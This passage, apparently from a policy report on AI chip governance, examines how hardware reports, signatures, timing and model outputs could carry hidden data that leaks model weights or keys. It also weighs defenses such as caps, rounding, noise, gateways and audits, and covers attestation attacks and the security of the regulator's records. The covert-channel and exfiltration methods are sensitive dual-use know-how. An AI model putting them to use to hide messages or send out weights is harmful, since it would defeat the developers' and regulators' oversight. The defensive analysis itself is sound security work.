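These figures are upper bounds on how much data could leak, because they assume that every byte can carry secrets. In practice, a recipient would soon notice if the chip identities and dates made no sense. Compression would let a thief send out a model faster. In *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) shrank a small model to about a seventh of the size it would have at one byte per weight, with little loss of quality. If this worked as well on a very large model, it would cut the 9.5 years to about 16 months.

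Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* that a model stolen over months or years may be worthless by the time the thief has all of it. Nobody would want a nine-year-old model, but a four-month-old one might still be worth having. A regulator who adopts longer signatures should therefore consider less frequent reports. With one report a day instead of one an hour, a theft that took four months would take more than eight years.

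Small secrets get no such protection. A 32-byte encryption key fits in a single 120-byte report. If the thief had already copied an encrypted file of the model's weights, that one report could be enough to unlock it. A training setting such as the learning rate takes only a few bytes, and the answer to a yes-or-no question about a company's plans takes one bit. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (2026) similarly concludes that, for data hidden in a model's answers to users, very low rates may slow the theft of weights enough but don't stop the theft of small secrets.

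Size limits therefore protect bulk secrets such as weights and large training datasets well, but they do little to protect keys, settings and business facts. They also don't stop a recipient from inferring facts from an honest report, because those facts leak without anyone hiding them in it.

### Caps on a developer's outgoing traffic

Some developers already use the size of their models as a defense. Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on AI safety, proposed capping all the data that leaves the servers running a model, so that an attacker who had taken over those servers couldn't send out the weights faster than the cap allowed. Redwood's post gave about a 25% chance that this would cheaply keep weights from leaving over the network, and a 60% chance that compressing the model's answers and restricting uploads would at least be a useful defense.

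Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reported in May 2025 that it had put "preliminary" limits on data leaving the systems that hold its model weights. It hoped eventually to make the limits strict enough that an attacker would struggle greatly to send out a model before being detected. The company had already had to find out what data was leaving its systems and why as part of this work.

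A cap can't be lower than the amount of data customers need. *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights*, a follow-up to the Redwood proposal, estimates that OpenAI produces about one terabyte of text a day, roughly the size of the model in the example above. With a cap at that level, a thief who could use all of the traffic would need only about a day to steal the model. The follow-up therefore proposes compressing the text so that the cap can be lower.

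If 100,000 chips each sent a 120-byte governance report every hour, the reports would total 288 megabytes a day, about 0.03% of that terabyte. For a company whose model answers questions from the public, they would add almost nothing to the risk of losing the model. They matter more at a site that only trains models, because it sends out little else and the reports could be a noticeable part of its traffic. Such a site could give the reports their own small data allowance and block anything above it.

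### Fixed fields, rounding and delay

A report can also be made less revealing by changing what goes into it, but each change costs the regulator something.

The easiest step is to fix the fields and their possible values in advance. A field that holds one of 200 country codes needs only eight bits, while 100 characters of free text take 800. The regulator loses no accuracy on the questions the fields were designed to answer, but can't ask for anything else later. This may cause problems for rules about training. Ansari warns that training and inference may become harder to tell apart as their methods converge, so fields that distinguish them today could stop doing so.

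Rounding removes details that the rule doesn't need. If a chip rounded its average power to the nearest 100 watts, the 493 and 516 watts from the Qwen3 models would both become 500, and the clue to their size would disappear. The regulator could still tell a nearly idle chip at 120 watts from a busy one at 600.

A usage total can be rounded in the same way. If the 100,000-chip cluster rounded its running total to the nearest 10²⁴ operations, the error at the end of its run would be at most about 0.25%. A check against a limit of 10²⁶ would be uncertain only for runs that ended within half a percent of the limit. The published total would change only about every seven hours, which would hide short interruptions. The cluster should add up its chips' exact counts before rounding, because rounding 100,000 counts separately could produce a much larger error.

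Delay leaves the figures exact but makes them less useful to everyone. If usage reports arrived 90 days late, neither a rival nor the regulator could follow a 60-day training run as it happened. The regulator would first learn of the run a month after it ended. That may be acceptable for checking a developer's yearly declaration, but not for stopping a forbidden run. It would also give a smuggler a 90-day head start. Delay doesn't protect a stolen encryption key either, because the key remains useful until its owner replaces it.

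### Pooling and added noise

Pooling combines data from many chips into one figure for a building or a company. It hides individual customers well because the ups and downs in their use partly cancel out. Kimpson and colleagues note that the total fluctuation of independent services grows only with the square root of their number. A hundred services draw 100 times as much power as one, but their total fluctuates only 10 times as much.

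A large training run remains visible in pooled power readings because its chips speed up and pause together. Pooling can therefore protect a cloud company's customers while still letting a regulator look for large-scale training. However, the regulator can no longer tell which chips were involved, and a small run may be undetectable among other work.

Pooling is a poor choice for export control. If 500 of a site's 10,000 chips disappeared, the site's total would fall by about 5%, but a week of light use could just as easily cause that drop. A location check has to account for each chip separately.

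Adding noise means changing each figure by a random amount before sending it. Small amounts hide little. In simulations by Kimpson and colleagues, meter noise of about 0.5% of the average reading was negligible compared with the fluctuations caused by the work itself.

Larger amounts hide a single reading but not a steady pattern, because a recipient can average the noise away. If the noise has a typical size of *σ*, the average of *n* readings has a typical error of

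*σ* / √*n*

Suppose a chip adds noise of 100 watts to each hourly power reading. One reading can't reveal the 23-watt difference between the smallest and largest Qwen3 models. Averaging 76 readings, which takes just over three days to collect, reduces the typical error to about 11.5 watts, and the difference starts to become detectable. Sending fewer readings would hide the difference for longer, as would keeping the same random error for a whole month instead of drawing a new one every hour.

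The same arithmetic helps a regulator who cares only about the total. Across 100,000 chips, independent noise of 100 watts per chip changes the average by only about 0.3 watts, so the regulator gets an accurate figure for the fleet even though each chip's figure is imprecise. The chip would have to add the noise itself, since an owner who added it could use it to disguise the true figures. But it is easy to hide a message in random digits, so users would need some way to check how the chip had chosen them.

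## How users can check that nothing else leaves

Fixed formats and rounding protect secrets only if the chip follows them, which is hard for its user to check. The chip signs its reports, so changing even one bit invalidates the signature. Many reports are also encrypted, and they come from firmware that the user can neither read nor replace. These protections against forged reports also stop an honest owner from finding out whether the chip maker, or an intruder at the chip maker, has added extra data to the reports.

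*Algorithm Substitution Attacks from a Steganographic Perspective* (2017) points out that people who use closed software have to trust its developers not to have hidden a back door in the cryptography, and that this is especially true of cryptographic hardware. Users of AI chips who want more than the maker's word can examine the chip and its code. They can also assume the chip has a back door and control the wire that carries its reports.

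### From a written promise to running code

Publishing a specification is the easiest way to let users check what a chip sends, but also the weakest. The specification lists the fields in a report, their lengths and how often the chip sends reports, so a user can notice one that is too long or comes at the wrong time. The user still can't tell what the encrypted or random-looking parts contain. A general promise, such as Nvidia's statement that its GPUs have no tracking hardware, kill switches or back doors, gives the user even less to check.

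It is better if the reporting agent's code is open, as it is for Fleet Intelligence. According to Nvidia, customers can also have the agent write sample output to their own machines, so they can see which readings it takes. But the agent passes on whatever it receives from the GPU, including a signed attestation from closed firmware. Reading the code also doesn't show what happens to the data later. Nvidia plans to keep gathering anonymous fault signals from all its installations to use in software that predicts failures.

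A customer who installs a ready-made program has to trust that it came from the published source. Compiling the source and comparing the two files usually can't confirm this, because compilers add details such as the time and the names of folders. In a reproducible build, the developers remove these differences, so anyone who compiles the same source gets an identical file. If the maker ships something else, one careful outsider can then expose it, which benefits every other user.

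Open firmware with reproducible builds would also let users check the code inside the chip. They would know exactly which program the maker had signed, but not whether it was safe. Two of the most notorious bugs in OpenSSL, a widely used cryptography library, went undiscovered for more than two years even though anyone could read its source code.

Small programs are easier to check. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) contrasts the Linux operating system, which has millions of lines of code and more than 1,000 security flaws found in recent years, with hypervisors (programs that keep virtual machines apart) of only tens of thousands of lines. Code that only answers location checks could be smaller still, perhaps small enough for formal verification, a mathematical proof that a program behaves as its specification requires. O'Gara and colleagues see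 a similar advantage in a separate module that only stores keys and performs cryptography. Its simplicity makes hidden flaws less likely, although it would still sign false data if the rest of the chip supplied it.

Attestation connects the firmware file to a particular chip. A user who had built the firmware from source could compare its fingerprint with the one the chip signs. For now, users depend on Nvidia's reference values, and in Fleet Intelligence an Nvidia service compares the fingerprints and returns a pass or fail. A pass is good evidence that no outsider has swapped the firmware, but it can't reveal anything Nvidia itself put there.

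Malicious firmware might also report a false fingerprint, because the firmware takes part in measuring itself. Baker and colleagues suggest physically examining the memory that holds the first code to run, since everything loaded later depends on it. Fleet Intelligence checks each GPU daily or on request, so the firmware could change between checks. Possible remedies include checks at random times and a hardware counter that rises whenever the chip runs without approved firmware.

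### From the design to the silicon

A hidden circuit could leak data even if the firmware is perfect. In an outside audit of the chip design, specialists study the files the factory uses to make the chip, usually under a confidentiality agreement. They might look for a connection between the memory that holds model weights and the part that signs reports. A clean audit shows only that these specialists found no such connection in the time they had, but that is good evidence if they are skilled and independent.

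Such audits seem to be uncommon. Hardware-security academics told Baker and colleagues that chip companies rarely ask leading research labs to test their products. Intel reported that its own staff found all 21 hardware flaws it discovered in 2024. An open design for the root of trust would make an audit easier, but the auditors would have to confirm that the rest of the chip used it, because it could be a decoy.

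A factory could also make a chip that differs from the design the auditors approved. To check for this, investigators take random chips apart, photograph the circuits with an electron microscope and compare the images with the design files. *Detecting manipulations in microchips*, from Ruhr University Bochum, describes how this method found 37 of 40 deliberate changes. All About Circuits reported that the method also raised about 500 false alarms and did worse on the 28-nanometer chip, which had the smallest features of those tested. Leading AI chips are made with much finer processes.

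Better image analysis can catch more changes, but not all of them. Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026), in *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, reanalyzed the same images with an improved method and missed none of the planted changes. But they also found standard circuit elements that do different things and look alike in the images. They designed a back door for a small open-source processor by swapping such elements, and this kind of inspection would not reveal it. Designers can identify the look-alikes in advance and leave them out of security-critical chips, with little loss of speed or space. A buyer who plans to rely on sampling should therefore ask for this before the factory makes the chips.

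Sampling destroys the chips it examines, so its usefulness depends on how many chips have been altered. Suppose 1,000 chips in a cluster of 100,000 contain a hidden circuit, and investigators always recognize it when they take a chip apart. Examining about 300 random chips would give them a 95% chance of finding one with the circuit. At $30,000 per chip, the H100 price that Baker and colleagues use, this would destroy $9 million of hardware. If only 10 chips contained the circuit, investigators would need to examine about 26,000 to have the same chance. Sampling therefore works well against a change made to every chip, since examining a handful is enough, but it is almost useless against a few altered chips slipped into one customer's order.

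By December 2026, customers could get only part of this evidence.

| Means of assurance | What makers offered |
| --- | --- |
| Published specification | Nvidia describes the kinds of data that Fleet Intelligence collects, but no law yet sets a format for governance reports |
| Open reporting agent | Available from Nvidia |
| Open firmware with reproducible builds | Nvidia keeps most GPU firmware closed |
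| Attestation | Available on Nvidia GPUs and on Intel and AMD server processors; Google, Huawei and Graphcore had built or announced confidential computing by 2025 |
| Outside design audit | Occasional; Intel has had partners for security reviews, while Nvidia had no program of rewards for reporting flaws as of 2025 |
| Physical sampling | Academic experiments, mostly on older kinds of chips |

The biggest gap is open firmware, because attestation is worth much more to users who can read the code it vouches for.

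### A gateway on the only way out

A user-run gateway can limit what leaves even if the firmware is malicious. The gateway is a small computer that the user buys and programs, and it sits on the only route between the chips and the recipient. All governance data passes through it in readable form. It forwards only messages that match a fixed format, and it keeps a log.

For this to work, the chip has to sign its messages without encrypting them. The gateway can encrypt them before sending them over the internet. The recipient can still detect forged or altered messages, because the gateway doesn't have the chip's private key and so can't produce valid signatures for them. In a location check, a dishonest owner also gains nothing by using the gateway to delay or block replies, since a delay makes the chip look farther away and a missing reply is suspicious. Usage reports would need serial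 numbers so that the recipient could tell if the owner had withheld one.

Security researchers have studied similar devices, called "active wardens," since the 1980s. A warden intercepts traffic and rewrites any field in which a sender could hide a message. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2003 software prototype and a later version, on modified network switches, that handled 100 gigabits per second. The paper's own design covers all of a data center's outside traffic. It sets unused padding to zero, replaces arbitrary numbers in the address information and sends packets on a fixed schedule, so that neither the numbers nor the timing can carry a message.

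A gateway can't rewrite anything that the chip has signed. If a report includes a temperature of 61.37 degrees, malicious firmware could hide stolen data in the last two digits, and the gateway couldn't detect it. Cankaya and colleagues leave such readings to the rules, which would have to limit how many temperatures, fan speeds and precise timestamps may go out. A gateway can check every field of a location reply but can't verify most sensor readings, which is a practical reason to prefer short reports to full telemetry.

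The gateway also protects only the route it sits on. Malicious firmware could hide data in a model's answers to the public instead of in governance reports, and anyone with a customer account could collect it. Even with checks that rerun samples of the model's work, Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a fully used cluster of 200,000 GPUs could leak about 40 megabits per second this way, enough to send out a one-terabyte model in under three days. Hourly reports of 120 bytes from the same chips would total about 0.05 megabits per second, so ordinary traffic is the larger concern for a company that distrusts its chips this much.

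Cloud customers usually can't install a gateway, because the cloud company controls the wires. They could ask for a copy of the log entries for the chips they rent, but they would have to trust the cloud company to keep the log honestly.

### The hidden channel in a signature

Random values are the best place to hide data because nobody can say what they should have been, and many signatures depend on them. One common kind works much like the zero-knowledge proof described earlier, with the chip's private key as the secret *x*. For each message, the chip picks a new random number *r* and computes *t* = *gʳ* and

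*s* = *r* + *cx*

where *c* is now a fingerprint of *t* and the message instead of a verifier's challenge. The signature consists of *t* and *s*.

Because every choice of *r* gives a valid signature, malicious firmware could try different values until the last eight bits of *t* matched eight bits of a secret. This would take 256 attempts on average, and the signature would pass every ordinary check. At eight bits per report, a 256-bit encryption key would leak in 32 reports, or 32 hours if the chip reports hourly.

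The leak is much faster if the recipient knows *x*. The firmware could then use the stolen key itself as *r*, and the recipient would recover it from a single report by calculating *s* − *cx*. A chip maker could do this if it had kept copies of its chips' private keys, so users have good reason to ask how the factory creates those keys and whether any copies survive.

Deterministic signatures narrow the channel. The chip calculates *r* from the message and a secret by a fixed rule, so the same message always gets the same signature. But nobody without the secret can confirm that the firmware followed the rule. A gateway could send the same challenge twice and compare the answers, which would catch firmware that chose a new *r* each time, but not firmware that stored its earlier answers and repeated them.

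Some signature methods allow only one valid signature for each message, so a chip can't hide data in its choice of signature. RSA has this property when it uses fixed padding and a properly made key. An ordinary check with the public key then confirms that the signature is the only valid one. RSA signatures are often 256 or 384 bytes long, but none of those bytes can carry anything else. A large quantum computer could forge these signatures, however, so RSA isn't a long-term solution.

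Another approach is for the chip and the gateway to choose the random number together:

1. The chip picks a random number *r₁* and sends the gateway *t₁* = *g* to the power *r₁*.
2. The gateway picks its own random number *r₂* and sends it to the chip.
3. The chip signs with *r* = *r₁* + *r₂*.
4. The gateway checks that *t* equals *t₁* multiplied by *g* to the power *r₂*.

The chip can't manipulate *t* to encode a hidden message, because it must commit to *t₁* before it receives *r₂*. The gateway never obtains *r₁*, so it can't compute the chip's secret key. A practical version needs further steps to stop a dishonest owner from exploiting many signings at once.

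*True2F* (2018) applied this idea to the small hardware tokens that people use to log in to websites. The token keeps the whole secret key, and the user's browser makes sure that the token chooses its signing randomness properly. AI chips could do the same, but their makers would have to add this exchange to the firmware that signs reports.

### One location check through the gateway

Suppose a landmark wants to check a chip in Singapore once an hour, and the chip and the gateway already support jointly chosen randomness. The check could go as follows:

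1. The landmark sends a 32-byte random number. The gateway confirms that it came from the right landmark, has the right length and is the only challenge that hour.
2. The gateway adds 32 random bytes of its own, takes a 32-byte fingerprint of the combination and passes it to the chip.
3. The chip and the gateway choose the random part of the signature together.
4. The chip signs the fingerprint and returns its identity and the signature.
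5. The gateway checks the length, looks up the identity in the owner's inventory and tests the signature.
6. Exactly one millisecond after passing on the challenge, the gateway sends the landmark the chip's identity, the gateway's own random bytes and the signature. It also saves a copy in the log.

The landmark combines its number with the gateway's bytes, recomputes the fingerprint and checks the signature. The message is 112 bytes long: 16 for the identity, 32 for the gateway's number and 64 for the signature. Hourly messages from 100,000 chips would add about 98 gigabytes a year to the log, which is cheap to store.

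The gateway's random bytes also block hidden messages to the chip. Without them, an intruder at the landmark could choose a "random" number that malicious firmware would recognize as a command. Mixing in the gateway's bytes destroys any such command before it reaches the chip. The owner still can't have the chip sign answers in advance, because half of the input is unknown until the landmark sends it. Cankaya and colleagues leave the problem of blocking most hidden messages into a data center to future work, since prompts and uploaded files have no fixed format and are much harder to clean than a location challenge.

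The fixed release time stops the chip from encoding data in small delays, but it makes the location less precise. If the chip usually signs in 0.8 milliseconds, the gateway waits another 0.2 milliseconds, which extends the distance limit by 30 kilometers at light speed. An extra 30 kilometers is tolerable for a chip in Singapore but awkward near a border. The 10-millisecond window that Cankaya and colleagues use as an example for general traffic would add up to 1,500 kilometers, which is far too much for many location checks.

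The firmware could still send information by failing to answer. If an answer meant 1 and silence meant 0, each hourly check could carry one bit. A 256-bit key would take almost 11 days to send, and about half the checks would fail. The owner would see these failures in the log long before the whole key was sent. A thief willing to take longer could use fewer failures, so the owner should investigate any chip that fails more often than similar ones.

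### Attacks on attestation

Attestation depends on attackers being unable to extract its secret keys. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and Synkhronix showed that such keys can be extracted from widely used server processors. Their attack, *TEE.fail*, requires physical access to the machine. A device between the processor and its memory records the encrypted traffic, and the researchers used regularities in the encryption to recover the keys. The equipment cost less than $1,000, whereas earlier work had estimated around $170,000 for a comparable setup.

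The attack defeated Intel's and AMD's confidential computing systems on servers with DDR5 memory, the current standard. SecurityWeek explained that two similar attacks disclosed weeks earlier, WireTap and Battering RAM, worked only on the older DDR4. The Hacker News (2025) quoted the researchers as saying that some of the attestation keys came from fully updated machines with trusted status, so installing the latest software did not prevent the attack.

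The attack affected Nvidia's GPUs indirectly. Their confidential computing relies on a protected virtual machine on the server's main processor, and the researchers used the stolen processor keys to run AI work without the promised protection. The published accounts describe keys taken from Intel and AMD processors, not the private key inside the GPU. The attack therefore doesn't show that a smuggler could forge a GPU's reply to a landmark, but it does weaken any check that needs both the processor and the GPU to authenticate a whole server.

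Intel (2025) published an advisory covering its fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon Scalable processors and its Xeon 6 line, and repeated that it considers physical attacks of this type out of scope. AMD also published an advisory, and according to SC Media, neither company planned to issue a fix. This position is defensible for a product that mainly protects cloud customers from remote intruders, but it is a poor fit for governance, where the attacker may be the chip's owner.

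How much users can rely on attestation depends on who has physical access to the machine. A company that runs its own guarded data center can still use attestation to detect firmware that a remote attacker has replaced. A cloud customer has less reason for confidence, because a technician with cheap equipment might extract a key and use it to sign a false attestation for an unprotected machine. The customer would then send model weights to that machine. Cloud customers therefore need evidence about locks, cameras and staff as well as a valid signature.

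The attacks also affect proposals to have a protected program check a developer's work and send out only the verdict. An owner who extracted the right keys might be able to forge a verdict or read the regulator's secret test questions. A user-run gateway is less exposed because it inspects the messages themselves instead of relying on an attestation about the software that produced them. It can confirm that a message contains only the verdict and the data needed to check it, but not that the verdict is true.

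### Openness and resistance to tampering

Openness helps attackers as well as users. The first code a chip runs often sits in memory that nobody can rewrite, so publishing it could reveal a flaw that the maker can never repair.

Keeping firmware secret, though, works least well against states, the attackers who matter most. As Rohlf notes, disguising the code guarantees no protection against a state that has extracted the firmware, and such an attacker would also try to steal the source code from the company or its engineers' devices. Closed firmware may delay a smuggling ring, but it also prevents honest users from seeing what the code does for as long as they own the chip.

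O'Gara and colleagues suggest a compromise in which the maker publishes how the governance mechanism works and nothing else about the chip. This would cover most of what a user needs to know about outgoing data, including the message format, the signing code and the rules for choosing random numbers. The private keys would stay secret, and details such as the exact position of tamper sensors could too. Publishing the mechanism wouldn't prove that the unpublished parts of the chip don't interfere with it. An auditor would have to check that under a confidentiality agreement, or the user could rely on a gateway.

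The case for making the governance code public is stronger than the case for keeping it secret. The code can be short, many specialists could examine it before the factory fixes it in silicon, and its security should depend on the keys. The case for publishing the full design of an AI chip is weaker, because the design is far harder to review and far more valuable to a competitor.

### Hardware for parties that distrust each other

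Rival governments have a harder problem because neither would accept the other's chip maker, auditor or gateway. Baker and colleagues propose that both sides use identical monitoring devices with simple, open designs that experts from each side have examined. The side under inspection could watch the devices being made, scan them for additions and take a random sample apart. It could also physically limit how much data they send. The inspecting side would use tamper-evident enclosures and open some of them periodically to check for tampering.

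Firmware has to be checked against reference values. Baker and colleagues suggest that if neither side trusts the chip's designer to supply these values, the two sides could jointly simulate a proper start-up inside a protected system and record the fingerprints it produces. The two sides would also need a way to cancel the designer's signing keys, because the designer could otherwise sign an update that replaces the approved firmware.

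Cankaya and colleagues try to avoid any processor that both sides must trust. In their gateway, the inspectors' equipment computes fingerprints of the data center's traffic and sends out only those fingerprints. A passive splitter divides the light in the optical fiber, so the operator receives a copy of every bit that goes to the inspectors and can check that nothing but fingerprints is sent. The operator also controls the timing of these messages, which prevents the inspectors' equipment from signaling through small delays.

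When the gateway needs random numbers, the two sides generate them with a digital coin flip. Each side commits to a string of bits before either reveals its own. The device then compares the strings position by position, writing 1 where they differ and 0 where they match. If one side chose 1011 and the other 0110, the result is 1101. Neither side can control the result, which is unpredictable as long as one of them chose its bits at random.

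This removes the need to trust a shared chip, but the building still needs guarding because a hidden radio, or a signal sent through the power lines, would bypass the gateway. Cankaya and colleagues have tested parts of the design only in a software simulation, and they call for a hardware demonstration and for outside specialists to attack the design.

A neutral group of computers for checking a developer's work, like the one Shavit proposed, is more demanding. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) calls computing infrastructure that both sides trust "a tall order." *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) found that no single check on chip design and manufacturing gives enough protection. It recommends using neutral verification bodies and applying the strictest checks to the chips where an attack would do the most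 damage. A small signing chip or gateway would be a good place to start, because inspectors could examine it far more thoroughly than a GPU.

Some of the parts already exist, such as OpenTitan and Caliptra, two open designs for a root of trust. Ansari notes that the FlexHEG researchers recommend using one of them for their guarantee processor. Ansari also argues that such hardware should aim to make tampering evident, as nuclear inspectors do with seals, because making it impossible is unrealistic. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative expected its hardware lab to release a first design profile in late 2026 and proof-of-concept systems later. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a demonstration gateway would cost about as much as employing a few engineers for several months.

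## What security the recipients should meet

A gateway can make sure that only a chip's identity and a signed reply leave the building, but it can't control what happens to them afterwards. The recipient stores them on its own computers, along with the replies from every other company's chips. An intruder who breaks into those computers can get the data without a hidden channel.

### A dull record worth stealing

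Short, infrequent reports make it hard to smuggle a model out of a data center, but they don't protect the archive that the recipient builds up over years. If a government kept a 200-byte record for each of a million exported chips, listing the serial number, site, owner, end user and date of the last check, the whole archive would take up 200 megabytes. A thief with a 100-megabit-per-second connection could copy it in 16 seconds.

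A single line of the record would interest hardly anyone, but a smuggler with the whole record could look up which chips had stopped responding and which shell companies were already under suspicion. A cloud company could use it to find its competitors' customers. An intelligence agency could use it to look for secret military sites, many of them belonging to US allies, because the Chip Security Act covers only chips sent abroad.

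The recipient has to keep the record accurate as well as secret, because some intruders would rather change it than copy it. If a smuggler's accomplice marked 500 chips as scrapped, nobody would expect replies from those chips, and their disappearance would go unnoticed.

BIS, the most likely government recipient, also holds other companies' secrets. After hackers broke into the bureau in 2006, the security technologist Bruce Schneier pointed out in *Bureau of Industry and Security Hacked* that makers of encryption hardware had to give the bureau detailed designs to get an export license. A thief who found such designs alongside a chip record might learn both where a device was and how its security worked.

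### What the law asks of the recipient

The June 2026 amendment in the U.S. House of Representatives, which would let the Secretary of Commerce keep such a record, contains little about protecting it. When proposing regulations, the Secretary would have to seek public comment on guidance about how companies and agencies should share information securely. The Secretary would also have to explain how the rules apply in countries that protect personal data or require companies to store data locally. Unless the rules allow some flexibility in those countries, a foreign cloud company might have to break either its own country's law or American law.

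The duty to prioritize confidentiality and cybersecurity risks applies only to the enhanced mechanisms that may follow the first rule. The assessments for those mechanisms must consider whether they could introduce new weaknesses into the chips. Where necessary, the department would also support research on sharing information without exposing intellectual property. These clauses mainly concern the mechanisms and the chips, and none specifies how BIS should protect its own record.

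The amendment does not set a security standard for any recipient. It also does not limit how long the department may keep the data or require anyone to warn a company whose records have leaked. The compromise text of December 8, which is not yet law, may have closed these gaps.

Congress has a fair reason to let regulators choose the standard, because standards change every few years and a law could tie recipients to an old one. But the amendment doesn't require the Secretary to choose a standard before starting the record, although it could.

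The amendment applies the confidentiality rule of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which appears in the U.S. Code's *Enforcement* section on export controls. The rule requires the department to withhold information it obtains through licensing, reporting duties and investigations from the public, even if someone files a freedom-of-information request. The Secretary can make an exception in the national interest. A competitor therefore couldn't get the chip record just by requesting it.

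The same rule requires officials who obtain information relevant to enforcement to pass it to every appropriate agency with enforcement duties, unless doing so would endanger intelligence or police sources. Other agencies can receive it case by case. The chair or senior minority member of a relevant congressional committee can also demand it, but the committee may publish confidential material only if the full committee decides that secrecy is against the national interest. Each recipient might store its own copy, and the rule sets no security requirements for those copies.

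Congress has protected some other data more strictly. The sharing duty does not cover protected census information, and agencies may disclose tax returns only as tax law allows. Congress could protect chip locations in a similar way.

A company that considered the safeguards too weak would have trouble challenging them in court, because the amendment adopts a provision that exempts export-control decisions from the usual federal law on rulemaking and judicial review. The amendment separately requires public consultation, so companies could still object before the rule took effect.

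### Break-ins at the Commerce Department

Attackers have been breaking into BIS computers for at least 20 years. In 2006, intruders attacked unattended workstations overnight, according to CRN's *Chinese Hackers Hit Commerce Department*. The bureau had to replace hundreds of computers to remove the malicious code. A spokesman said there was no evidence of compromised data, according to InternetNews' *Hackers Target Commerce Dept. Computers*. From September 1, employees could use the internet only on machines not connected to the bureau's network.

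A security standard for recipients also has to cover their suppliers. In 2023, hackers based in China got into mailboxes at 22 organizations, including BIS accounts and the email of Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo. The Record reported that a government review board blamed a "cascade of security failures at Microsoft." The Commerce Department could have followed every rule for its own staff, and the hackers could still have read its email.

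The most detailed evidence comes from a test that the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General described in *BIS Needs to Improve Its Incident Response Capabilities to Handle Sophisticated Cyberattacks* (2025). The testers simulated an intruder or dishonest employee who already had access to three BIS networks. They installed hidden connections, guessed passwords and moved from one machine to another.

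On one network, BIS did not notice the attack, even when the testers tried to set off alarms. None of the computers they reviewed there had the detection software that the security plan required. Staff wrongly assumed that the wider department was providing it. On the other two networks, BIS discovered the attack after about nine days, and only because the testers deliberately triggered an alert.

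The response was also incomplete. Staff disabled one account but not the same user's administrator account. They blocked one of the testers' internet addresses on one network but not on the others. Meanwhile, the testers had sent out more than 100,000 invented records, including passport and Social Security numbers, by email and other routes. BIS found out four days later, when it analyzed the incident.

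The inspectors also found default or weak passwords on hundreds of accounts. BIS gave the inspectors an administrator password that it used on many machines, without checking whether they were entitled to it.

Because the testers started inside the networks, their results show how much a dishonest employee could have taken, but not how easily an outsider could get in. BIS accepted all 13 recommendations and may be much better prepared by the time a chip record exists. But the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Top Management Challenges FY 2026* still concluded that the department's cybersecurity program could not be considered effective overall.

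In January 2024, an intruder broke into a tool that another US regulator, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, used to collect security plans and surveys from chemical plants. The tool was much like a system for keeping chip records. The agency said the files were encrypted and that it had found no evidence of theft, but it still warned the companies.

### Standards that regulators could adopt

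The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes SP 800-53, a catalog of more than 1,000 security and privacy controls for federal computer systems. An agency rates the harm a breach could do as low, moderate or high and starts from a matching set of controls. BIS already has to follow rules based on this catalog, which makes its test results more worrying. One control BIS had skipped was threat hunting, in which staff search for intruders who have not set off an alarm. Threat hunting is in the catalog but not in any of the three standard sets.

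An independent company that ran landmarks for the government would more likely come under SP 800-171, the standard for outside organizations that hold sensitive but unclassified federal information. The standard focuses more on keeping information secret than on keeping it accurate, so a regulator would need extra rules against false entries in the chip record.

Private companies often use ISO/IEC 27001, an international standard for managing information security, or a SOC 2 report, in which an accounting firm examines a company's controls. A Type 1 SOC 2 report covers the design of the controls on a given date, while a Type 2 report also tests whether they worked over a period of months. ISO/IEC 27001 and SOC 2 both let the organization choose many of its own controls. A customer who sees only the certificate or logo may not know whether the check covered the servers that hold chip data.

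*Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024), a RAND Corporation report, defines five security levels, each meant to stop a more capable group of attackers than the last. Level 4 is meant to stop a team of about 100 skilled people who work for a year with $10 million and the backing of a leading state. Level 5 is meant to stop a top state that spends up to $1 billion over several years. RAND designed the levels for model weights, but a regulator can use them to decide which attackers the recipient of chip data must withstand.

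| Standard | What it demands | Who checks | Attackers it is meant to stop |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NIST SP 800-53 | About 150 controls for low-impact systems and 370 for high-impact ones | The agency, with yearly reviews by its inspector general | A wide range, including foreign intelligence services |
| NIST SP 800-171 | 97 requirements in the 2024 revision, covering access, logs, training and encryption | Often the organization itself, or outside assessors for some defense contracts | Common intruders and insiders; a companion, SP 800-172, adds protection against advanced attackers |
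| ISO/IEC 27001 | A continuing process for finding and reducing risks, with 93 reference controls | Accredited private auditors, usually every year | Whichever attackers the organization's risk assessment covers |
| SOC 2 | Controls that meet set criteria for security and, if the company chooses, confidentiality or privacy | An independent accounting firm | No fixed class |
| RAND security levels | Increasingly strict limits on access, networks, hardware and staff | No official certifier | Amateurs at level 1, opportunistic professionals at 2, criminal gangs and insiders at 3, states at 4 and 5 |

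For a central chip record, level 4 is a sensible target. States have already targeted the Commerce Department, and the record would help them find smuggled chips and military sites. A SOC 2 report or an ISO certificate would be useful evidence of good management, but neither shows that the recipient could keep out a state. RAND did not think anyone could yet reach level 5, which is a good reason not to collect data that would need it.

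Whatever standard a regulator picks, somebody should test the recipient's systems every year by attacking them, and publish at least a summary of the results. BIS had a written plan, an approved list of controls and a security team, but only a test attack revealed that one of its networks had almost no working defenses.

### Practices that limit the damage

Separating duties makes it harder for one person to steal or falsify the record. Staff who run location checks shouldn't be able to mark chips as scrapped, and staff who edit the record shouldn't be able to erase the log of their changes. Copying the whole record could require approval from two people in different offices.

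Limiting access works best when the system counts what each person opens. An investigator who can look up only 40 chips a day, 250 days a year, would need 100 years to copy a record of a million chips. The limit protects the record much as upload limits protect model weights. It fails if an intruder takes over an administrator's account that has no limit. The testers collected BIS passwords, which suggests this could happen.

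Deleting replies soon after they arrive reduces what a thief can find. A chip that is checked hourly would send 43,800 successful replies in five years. A recipient that deleted them after 30 days would hold only 720 per chip, less than 2% as many, and could keep the date of the last successful check for longer. Investigators would object that smuggling cases can take years and that an old reply may matter later.

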